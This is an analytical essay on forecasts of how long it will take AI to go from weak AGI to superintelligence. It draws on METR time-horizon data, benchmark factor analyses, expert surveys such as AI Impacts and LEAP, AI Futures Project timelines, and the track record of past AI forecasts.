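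METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the 50% horizon at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time from other organisations are closer to four months.

The 80% horizons are much shorter. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a shorter horizon at 50% but a slightly longer one at 80%, 32 minutes, so which model was ahead depended on the success rate required.

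Opus 4.5 has an 80% horizon of 27 minutes and a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, a gap of about 3.4 doublings. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that the 80% horizon doubles every 4.2 months, so AI would need about 14 months to go from completing tasks of a given length half the time to completing them 80% of the time. METR models success as a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, so these two horizons also imply a 90% horizon of about seven minutes. If that horizon doubled at the same rate, it would reach 289 minutes almost two years after the 50% horizon did. Estimates from the far end of a fitted curve are not very trustworthy, but this one is a useful caution against treating the 50% horizon as what AI can now do reliably.

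Errors also add up over a long job. A model with an 80% chance of success at each of ten consecutive steps completes all ten about 11% of the time. Its chances are much better if it can notice its mistakes and go back to fix them. In Epoch AI's study of competition mathematics, GPT-5 solved more than 67% of fairly hard problems on average, but solved every one of them at least once in four attempts. On problems like these, a reliable way to recognise the right answer would remove most of the remaining gap.

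METR's chart gives Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Estimating the task length at which a model fails half the time requires plenty of tasks that it fails, and the suite has too few very long ones. Small choices in fitting the curve can therefore change the estimate a lot. A correction in March 2026 cut the values for recent models by up to 20%, and the original 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to more than twenty. The trend over several years is solid, but we can't use it to determine whether the latest model's horizon is 16 hours or 40.

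Reliability is a problem partly because AI fails at different tasks than people do. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI will probably combine superhuman and subhuman abilities, even within one field, and make surprising errors that few people would make. If a person can prove a hard theorem, we can trust them with long division, but the same inference is weaker for an AI.

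### Whether abilities rise together

The statistical link between the weak-AGI and strong-AGI tests depends on whether one broad ability underlies performance on both. Researchers usually look for such an ability with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average of scores that accounts for the most variation between models.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) applied principal component analysis to 77 models' scores on standard benchmarks of the time. The first component captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three captured about 97%. They also used results from simpler tests and weaker models to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent carrying out tasks over many steps. Readers of the linked questions want to do something similar, which is to forecast a harder milestone from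 an easier one.

In 2025 Epoch AI found a similar pattern with newer and harder tests. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between tests in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between tests in different categories. But in its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explained only about half of the variation in scores. The second component, which was barely distinguishable from noise, separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. The Claude models were good at carrying out tasks on a computer and comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics.

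Studies from 2026 mostly agree that a single factor explains most of the variation in models' benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Zhu found that the first component explained 79.4% of the variation on twelve benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) is a partial exception. In it, the first component's share fell from 92% to 64% when models that specialise in reasoning arrived, but Krakauer had only four models from that period and says the sample is too small to confirm a change.

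The first component can capture a high share of the variation even when the abilities are unrelated. Suppose twelve skills are unrelated, but companies improve all of them every year. If release date spreads the scores out twice as much as everything else does, any two skills will correlate at 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, and the first component will capture about 82% of the variation. That is slightly more than Zhu found in real data.

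Zhu's results suggest that release date explains only part of the differences in the general factor. It accounts for about half of them in his data, whereas it would account for nearly all of them in my invented example. When he removed the effect of date, the first factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of that drop is very uncertain, and its interval includes zero.

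Epoch AI describes two cases that could produce the same scores. In the "deep" case, a single ability underlies every task, so improving it raises all the scores. In the "contingent" case, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Epoch AI takes Claude as weak evidence for the contingent case, since Anthropic focused on coding and the model did not also become excellent at mathematics. In either case, the scores can keep rising together as long as the funding continues. In the contingent case, however, passing the weak-AGI tests would be poor evidence about skills that nobody has paid to improve.

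How closely AI skills are correlated matters a great deal for superintelligence, which arrives only when AI has mastered the last skill it requires. Suppose it requires twenty skills, and AI has a 90% chance of mastering each within 28 months of weak AGI. The chance of mastering all twenty in that time is about 12% if the skills are independent and 90% if they are perfectly correlated. The general factor is the best evidence that the chance is closer to 90%, but only for skills in the data.

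The test batteries behind these studies include only tasks a computer can do with text, code and images, not robotics, so they cannot show whether a system that leaps ahead in mathematics will also learn to assemble a model car or cook a meal. When AI Impacts wrote its overview, it placed robots in the "fumbling and slow" part of the human range on some tasks. It could not say how long robots took to cross that range because they had not yet done so.

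### Shrinking gaps or convenient tasks

One reading of this record is that the gaps are shrinking. Chess took half a century, Go more than thirty years and ImageNet three, and the hardest mathematics benchmark of 2025 lasted 14 months. The chess and Go programs could do nothing else, while a single general model now improves on many benchmarks at once. On this reading, the older times come from a field with slow computers and very little money, so they are a poor guide to the next few years.

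The other interpretation is that AI advances quickly only on measurable tasks. Chess, ImageNet and FrontierMath all have clear scores, which let developers try thousands of variations and keep what works. Developers also have a reason to target a benchmark once it is famous. Driving and medical screening took longer because real-world success is harder to measure than performance on a test.

Hindsight distorts the comparison in two ways. A list of completed crossings leaves out tasks where AI is still stuck, so the average time looks too short. Benchmark builders also publish tests that current models fail, and people stop using those tests once models pass them. As a result, the benchmarks people remember are the ones where a rapid rise was possible.

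Scores have risen more slowly on a broader measure. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores systems on a wide range of human abilities and gives GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%. The models came out 29 months apart, while scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from 5% to 97.6% in about half that time. Equal gains in percentage points don't necessarily mean equal gains in ability, so the remaining 43 points could take much more or much less time than the last 30.

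I find the second reading more convincing for the gap question, because the superintelligence in that question includes so many skills that can't be scored quickly. The first reading fits mathematics and programming better, and there is some evidence that AI use now follows the scores closely. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Only 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research, and some of the rise may come from authors becoming more willing to admit using it.

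## What expert surveys and panels say about the gap

Few surveys ask how long the gap between two AI milestones will be. Most ask for dates, so readers have to subtract one from the other, which already caused trouble with the Metaculus forecasts. But some surveys assign questions to respondents at random, so differences between the answers to two questions can't be due to different kinds of people choosing to answer each one.

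### Two wordings of nearly the same event

For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published in leading AI venues. Some gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others gave dates for "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions ask what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and exclude cases like jury service, where being human is an advantage.

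*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that surveyed researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation a 50% chance only by 2116, 69 years later. Yet full automation should come no later than HLMI, because an occupation is made up of tasks, and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi asked whether researchers really expected to build AI that does everything better than people and then "effectively sit on that for several generations". Probably none of them did, but each researcher saw only one of the two questions, so the 69 years is the difference between two groups' answers and may not match any researcher's own forecast.

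Because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, the two groups should have held much the same views, so the difference in their answers must come from the questions, which differ in three ways. AI Impacts asked the HLMI group about tasks and the other group about occupations. It first asked the occupations group about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and had them think of a job that might be among the last to be automated. It told only the HLMI group to assume that science continues without major disruption.

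This assumption can't plausibly explain most of the difference. The researchers gave full automation a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. A smooth curve through those two points gives about 18% by 2047, compared with 50% for HLMI. For the assumption to explain all of the difference, the researchers would have to believe there was almost a two-in-three chance of a disruption serious enough to prevent full automation by 2047.

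*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasts, instead attributes the gap to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability. The instruction to ignore adoption excludes deployment from the definition, but some respondents may have counted it anyway. They may think of hospitals, licences and patients when they picture a working surgeon, but of a very capable computer when they picture "every task".

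AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the forecast date for HLMI had moved to 2042 and the date for full automation to 2098. The two dates were still 56 years apart, and AI Impacts still could not explain why the gap was so large.

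| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 2060 | 2164 | About 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Invitations to the 2024 survey went to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. Portfolio reports that the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues. The answers were 21 months old when they were published, so they don't show how researchers reacted to progress in 2025 and 2026.

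Calculating these dates involves some choices. Some respondents give the years by which they expect a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the milestone, while others give the chance of reaching it within fixed numbers of years, which tends to produce later dates. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers, averages the curves and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends pooling the answers about tasks and occupations and reporting a range instead. For the 2023 survey, the pooled answers give a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range is a fairer summary of what researchers think about automation, but it doesn't show how much their answers depend on the wording of the question.

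The HLMI date moved by five years in the fourteen months between the 2023 and 2024 surveys. Asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks", along with the other changes that came with it, moved the date by more than fifty years. The weak-AGI and strong-AGI questions differ in wording much more than the tasks and occupations questions do, so the 38-month gap between their medians could partly reflect how people respond to details such as a model car or an Atari game.

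### How quickly researchers expect superintelligence to follow

A few surveys ask about a gap directly. In the oldest, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013 and got 170 replies. They defined HLMI fairly modestly, as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They then asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of HLMI, and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 75%.

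The answers depended heavily on who responded. Attendees at AGI conferences gave 15% and 90%, while a group drawn from the hundred most cited AI researchers gave 5% and 50%. People who choose to work on AGI seem to expect a shorter gap than other AI experts do. This fits the suspicion that the few hundred people who answer Metaculus's gap question also expect a shorter gap.

AI Impacts has asked a similar question with its own, stricter definition of HLMI. In its 2022 survey, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years (*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, 2022). A lognormal curve through those two points has its median at about 19 years. The same method gives about 12 years for Müller and Bostrom's poll. Other curves would fit the same two points, so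 either figure could easily be off by several years.

The Metaculus crowd gives nearly even odds of superintelligence within two years of weak AGI, while the researchers give 10% within two years of HLMI. The two groups disagree by more than these figures suggest, because the researchers are counting from a much more advanced milestone. HLMI does every task better and more cheaply than people, which is far beyond what the four weak-AGI tests require.

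However, they may also be waiting for something more impressive. Metaculus's superintelligence only has to match the best people at every task, and HLMI already comes close to that. So AI Impacts' question starts roughly where Metaculus's gap ends, and the 19 years is a forecast of what happens afterwards. HLMI is a better match for the end of the gap. In late 2024 the Metaculus medians together implied superintelligence in about April 2031, while the researchers surveyed that December put HLMI in 2042. Medians don't add exactly, but the two groups still disagreed by roughly eleven years about nearly the same event.

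The researchers' views on speed are also hard to reconcile with their dates for full automation. In 2022 the median respondent gave an 80% chance that global technological improvement would become dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten, within thirty years of HLMI. Suppose HLMI arrives in 2042 and a tenfold speed-up comes as late as 2072. The 26 years from then until full automation in 2098 would contain about 260 years of progress at the old pace. It is hard to imagine which occupation would remain unautomated for that long if machines could already do every task in 2042.

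AI Impacts also asked about the argument for an intelligence explosion, describing a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and development and makes technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in 2023 a majority of respondents thought the argument had at least about an even chance of being broadly right. AI researchers as a group therefore seem to take rapid takeoff seriously when a survey describes it, but largely forget about it when they give dates for the automation of occupations.

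Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a more recent poll that asked the same people about AGI and superintelligence. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. About 22% of respondents said that AGI already exists, and another 24% expected it within two years. Only 6% said that superintelligence, defined as a system considerably better than the best experts across many intellectual fields, already exists.

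At least 16% of the respondents therefore think we are already in the gap, because AGI, by that definition, has arrived and superintelligence has not. The sample is small, though, and more than half of it thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, so the respondents disagree about whether AGI already exists as well as about what will happen next.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts including AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers. LEAP also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

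The panel's demanding definition of AGI requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system can cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

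These dates apply only if AGI arrives this century. If there is an 80% chance of that and half of those cases come by 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%. The expert quartiles are 2039 and 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057. This figure is rough, because multiplying the median answers to two questions may not reproduce any expert's view. Still, quoting 2050 as the experts' 50% date makes them sound about seven years more optimistic than they are.

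The question is also about a future panel vote, which could come long after the system itself. Similar wording caused a dispute in the forum discussion of *Introducing LEAP: The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute had asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", and reported the average answer of 23% as if it were the probability of rapid progress. A critic pointed out that respondents had not given a probability, and the institute corrected its report. Panellists are asked for a probability in the AGI question, but those who expect their colleagues to recognise AGI late should give a later date than they would for AGI itself.

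LEAP did not ask about the time between weak AGI and superintelligence, but in the same round its panellists forecast when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median forecast was 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters, so both groups put AGI about twenty years after this earlier milestone.

That is a long gap, even though the starting point is more relevant to AI research than any of the weak-AGI tests. But the panel may have placed the start too late. METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still running. If that horizon doubles about every four months, it will reach eight hours in less than half a year. *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) also argues that most forecasters underestimated recent progress. An earlier start would lengthen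 the gap if the panel kept its AGI date, but not if it moved that date earlier by the same amount. LEAP's published medians don't show which the panellists would do.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that asked how a milestone would change people's forecasts. Participants estimated how likely it was that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it had from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. The superforecasters' figure rose to 18% in a scenario where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

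If the 18% comes from the same superforecasters, the milestone multiplied their odds of fast progress by about 2.5. That still leaves a chance of more than 80% that progress will not speed up that much. Forecasters who think this way would presumably change their forecasts much less on hearing that a system had passed the weak-AGI tests, which have little to do with AI research.

### Forecasts from a single model

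The AI Futures Project expects a much shorter gap. It is the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and quickly becomes superintelligent. Its forecasts use three milestones on the way to superintelligence:

- An **automated coder** is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A **superhuman AI researcher** is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.
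- A **top-expert-dominating AI** is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks, and could automate all white-collar work.

The group's computer model simulates many possible futures, each of which passes through the milestones in order, so the model's forecasts are necessarily consistent with each other. Each simulated future gives the gap between any two milestones directly, so there is no need to subtract medians. The group's final forecasts are less closely tied to each other because the group adjusts the model's output using its own judgment.

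In January 2026, the group expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034, a gap of at most about four years, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave the next dates in August. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. They agreed on the model's structure but differed by more than two years on when the gap would start. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would not arrive until after October 2070.

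Then METR published its report on Anthropic. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028.

These two forecasts imply a very short gap. Suppose a forecaster gives the superhuman researcher a 75% chance of arriving before 2028 and top-expert-dominating AI a 50% chance. The second system should not come before the first, so in two thirds of the futures where the superhuman researcher arrives before 2028, top-expert-dominating AI does too. In those futures the gap is less than fourteen months, because the whole forecast period is shorter than that.

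The November post used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive. Extending recent trends with straight lines or simple curves gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. But most of those extrapolations stop there and leave out how automation would change the pace afterwards. Forecasts of that later period depend mainly on the group's full model and on a simpler one by Davidson, which puts superintelligence about a year away if software improvements alone can sustain an explosion. The agreement between methods about when the gap starts therefore doesn't provide much independent evidence about its length.

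To account for METR's findings, the group kept only the simulated futures in which AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026. In those futures, the median date for a superhuman researcher was February 2027. This is a sound way to update linked forecasts because it changes all the milestones together. But even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to such a large speed-up by then. When something that unlikely happens, the model itself may be wrong, and the few matching futures may not be a good guide to the rest of the forecast. Lifland and colleagues list possible faults in the model and say they reached no strong conclusions about them.

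Agreement among people who read the same report is also weaker evidence than it appears. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the people making the most alarmed forecasts as a small community. Even within it, not everyone reaches the same conclusion. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

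In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam rejects the trend that these forecasts extend. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest. The length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend would predict. Naam has little data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, so he and METR could both be right about the companies they looked at.

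### The gaps side by side

The table shows these gaps alongside the Metaculus forecast. The figures for Müller and Bostrom and for AI Impacts in 2022 come from the fitted curves, and the LEAP figures are differences between medians.

| Source | Start | End | Gap | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus gap question, autumn 2026 | Weak AGI | AI that matches the best people at every task | 28 months | Weak AGI arrives |
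| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | AI that does most professions as well as a typical person | AI far better than everyone in most professions | About 12 years | The starting point is reached |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | HLMI | AI vastly better than people at all professions | About 19 years | HLMI arrives |
| Portfolio on AI Impacts, 2024 | HLMI | Full automation of labour | 56 years | Undisrupted science, for HLMI only |
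| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | Eight-hour software tasks at 80% success | AGI | About 20 years | AGI before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | Eight-hour software tasks at 80% success | AGI | About 19 years | AGI before 2100 |
| Antena 3 on AI Futures, January 2026 | Autonomous coding | Superintelligence | At most about 4 years | None reported |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Top-expert-dominating AI | Under 14 months in many futures | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

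Some of the spread comes from differences in definition. The 56-year gap is almost entirely an effect of question wording and is little evidence about the future. AI Futures measures its gap from the point when AI can do AI research without people, so that gap should be shorter than one that starts with AI playing an Atari game. Its end point leaves out physical work, whereas the Metaculus system must also cook and play sport as well as the best people. If AI Futures is right about research but robots lag five years behind, the Metaculus gap could still be long.

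The forecasts also differ in whether they allow for a slowdown. Lifland and colleagues' August forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and the November forecasts exclude a substantial deliberate slowdown, but Metaculus users have to allow for one. Someone who gives a 50% chance to top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 without a slowdown, and a 30% chance to a slowdown long enough to delay it beyond that, should give an overall chance of 35%. Two forecasters who report 50% and 35% could therefore agree about how fast AI can advance, and differ only because one of them has included the chance of a slowdown.

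However, differences in definitions and conditions can't explain the gap between AI Futures and LEAP. Both describe AI that outperforms highly skilled people at nearly all non-physical work, but LEAP sets a lower bar, since its AI only has to beat the 90th percentile. LEAP's experts gave this a 25% chance by 2039, even assuming it happens this century. AI Futures gives its harder version at least a 35% chance before 2028. LEAP asked its question six months before METR's report came out, and some panellists have probably changed their dates since, but closing the gap would take a shift of more than a decade.

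AI Impacts' researchers expected HLMI eight years sooner than LEAP's experts expected AGI, and they answered well over a year earlier. The definitions don't explain this difference, because HLMI includes physical tasks and has to be cheaper than people, which makes it harder in most respects than LEAP's AGI. A survey date for "human-level AI" therefore depends on who answered as well as on how the term is defined.

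The deepest disagreement is about what follows once AI can do AI research. AI Futures expects most other intellectual work to follow within months. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed gave only a 10% chance that AI would become vastly better than people within two years of HLMI, although HLMI would by definition include AI research. In the January article by Antena 3, Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, said that AI would need many more practical skills for a scenario like *AI 2027* and that the real world has enormous inertia. AI Futures could answer that a superhuman researcher would be good at finding ways to teach AI those skills, but nobody has yet been able to test this.

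## How accurate past forecasts of AI progress have been

A few hundred modest forecasts about AI can already be checked, on subjects from benchmark scores and company revenue to the number of papers researchers publish. Forecasters did much better on some subjects than on others, and they expected too much in some areas and too little in others. Nobody can yet check forecasts of what happens after AI takes over AI research.

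### Three ways to score a forecast

The Brier score measures the accuracy of forecasts on yes-or-no questions by their average squared error. A survey by the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast, among other things, whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the danger from its models during 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports median forecasts of 60% for cyberattacks, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The squared errors are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, and their average is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters by, and the weapons forecast alone accounts for most of the total error.

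The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to forecasts of dates and numbers. It splits one question into many yes-or-no questions and averages their Brier scores. For example, traders on Manifold bet play money on *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath*, which covers the whole benchmark, not only Tier 4. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives the best score as 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, so AI passed 80% during 2026. The table shows the CRPS for the traders' probabilities from December 2024.

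| By the end of | Traders' probability | Did it happen? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0% | No | 0.00 |
| 2025 | 5% | No | 0.00 |
| 2026 | 20% | Yes | 0.64 |
| 2027 | 42% | Yes | 0.33 |
| 2028 | 69% | Yes | 0.09 |
| 2029 | 88% | Yes | 0.01 |
| 2030 | 97% | Yes | 0.00 |

The average is about 0.15. Someone who knew nothing and spread their probability evenly over the seven years would have scored 0.10, so the traders did worse. By July 2025, traders on *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath* had moved much of their probability to 2026, and the same calculation gives 0.04. Metaculus applies the same principle to a smooth curve instead of whole years.

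The log score depends only on the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. In December 2024 the traders put 15% on 2026, and an even spread would have put one seventh, or about 14.3%, on it. The traders' score is the natural logarithm of 15/14.3, or 0.05. Higher is better and an even spread scores zero, so they did very slightly better than that. They did worse on CRPS because most of their remaining probability was on years that were too late. The log score penalizes confident errors much more heavily than CRPS does. A forecaster who had put 0.1% on 2026 would have had a log score of about −5, and one who had ruled it out would have scored minus infinity, whereas the worst possible CRPS is 1.

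### Metaculus's record up to 2023

By mid-2021, Metaculus had resolved 41 yes-or-no questions about whether some AI development would happen by a given date. A quarter of the way through each question's duration, the community prediction had a Brier score of 0.203. That is almost exactly the score expected from those probabilities if the crowd were perfectly calibrated, meaning that events it calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time. But the probabilities implied about 17 developments, and only 11 happened. If the developments were independent, a calibrated crowd would see so few about 2.5% of the time. They probably weren't independent, so this is only weak evidence that the crowd expected too many developments.

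The crowd did worse at judging how uncertain its numeric forecasts were. Sixteen numeric questions with a clear bearing on AI progress had resolved, and 14 of the answers fell outside the middle half of the crowd's forecast. If the crowd were well calibrated, about eight should have fallen outside, and the chance of 14 or more would be about 0.2%, again assuming independence. The forecasts were too narrow, but they did not lean toward faster or slower progress, since eight answers showed faster progress than the crowd expected and eight showed slower.

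Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, found that his readers were also overconfident. He asked them for ranges that they were 90% sure contained the right answer. On a question about how well AI would do in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half of the readers can be right, whatever the answer turns out to be. The readers were overconfident on every other question too.

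Some of Metaculus's forecasts missed for reasons that had little to do with what AI could do. On one benchmark, scores barely moved because nobody seemed to have tried to raise them. On another question, a system met the technical conditions, but the question also required its developers to submit the result to a journal, and they had not. A third forecast missed because cryptocurrency mining pushed up the price of graphics chips. The Atari test in the weak-AGI question could also make a forecast miss for reasons that have little to do with AI's abilities.

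In March 2023 a critic claimed that the community's AI forecasts were close to chance. The forecasts' Brier score over the whole life of the questions was 0.237, compared with 0.126 for questions on all subjects. A year before resolution, the community prediction scored 0.254 on 13 AI questions, slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time, and 0.145 on 334 questions of all kinds.

Metaculus replied that the 0.237 figure came from a small sample. On all 64 yes-or-no AI questions that had resolved, the score was 0.207. Its staff also argued that hard questions produce poor scores even for perfect forecasters. A forecaster who correctly gives events a 70% chance will score 0.09 seven times in ten and 0.49 the other three, for an average of 0.21. Metaculus ran simulations that assumed every community prediction was exactly right, and the score on those 64 questions was still worse than 0.207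 almost a quarter of the time.

This is good evidence that the crowd was well calibrated, but weaker evidence that it knew much. A calibrated forecaster who always says either 29% or 71% would score about 0.207, so the community prediction was roughly that informative on a typical AI question. Always saying 50% is also a very easy baseline to beat. A little over a third of the events in the critic's data happened, and someone who knew that share in advance and forecast it every time would have scored about 0.23.

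Metaculus also had a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to users with good records and pushed the result towards 0% or 100% to correct for excessive caution. It scored 0.182 on the 64 questions. On the 13 questions with a forecast a year ahead, it scored 0.107, compared with the community's 0.254. That is a large difference, though the sample is small. The crowd's forecasts apparently contained useful information about AI that a simple median did not capture.

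On questions about dates and numbers, which matter more for the AGI questions, the order reversed and the community prediction did better than the Metaculus Prediction. Across 88 resolved AI questions, the community prediction had a CRPS of 0.096 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.103, where lower is better. An even spread over each question's range would have scored 0.172. Peter Mühlbacher, who worked on the analysis at Metaculus, explained that the crowd was already overconfident on the questions where it did worst, and that pushing its forecasts further towards the extremes made them worse.

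The difference between 0.096 and 0.172 is far too large to be luck, but an even spread is again easy to beat because it leaves out what everybody knows when the question opens, such as last month's score or last year's number of papers. A reader of the analysis asked for the data and code so that somebody without a stake in the result could repeat it. Mühlbacher pointed to Metaculus's public data service and offered to share the code on request.

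In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus for a tournament with prize money, and 69 of them had resolved clearly by June 2023. According to a review on Open Philanthropy's website, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks. They overestimated growth in supercomputing power and in the number of AI papers, and may have overestimated economic indicators too. These errors cancelled out when all the questions were pooled, so no overall bias was visible.

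The average log score in the tournament was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all of Metaculus's questions about dates and numbers. A score of 0.70 means forecasters typically gave the right answer between 1.6 and 2 times as much probability as an even spread would, depending on which kind of logarithm Metaculus used. Comparing the two averages is a little unfair, because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before anyone knew the answer. Forecasts made about two years ahead scored no worse than those made less than a year ahead, and scores were no better on questions with more forecasters.

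### Benchmark forecasts since 2022

Most of these questions resolved before ChatGPT's release or soon after. The best evidence on the years since comes from a 2022 tournament of 169 superforecasters and experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the tournament rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, and that 38 of its short-term questions had resolved by mid-2025. The table uses figures from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* to show the probability each group gave to the AI results that occurred.

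| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a set of exam questions | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The size of the gap between the groups depends on the scoring rule. For the olympiad, the experts' Brier score is 0.84 and the superforecasters' is 0.95, so both are very poor and the difference is small. The gap is much larger under the log score, because the experts gave the result almost four times as much probability as the superforecasters did.

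The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. So their low forecasts for AI did not come from a general belief that technology moves slowly.

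Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual members of either group were no more accurate than two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but not clearly more accurate than predicting that the trend would continue.

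The AI Digest survey has a better record on benchmarks. Its respondents mostly came from the website's newsletter and its followers on X, and half of them expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The starting scores in the table include results from OpenAI's o3 model where they had been published.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
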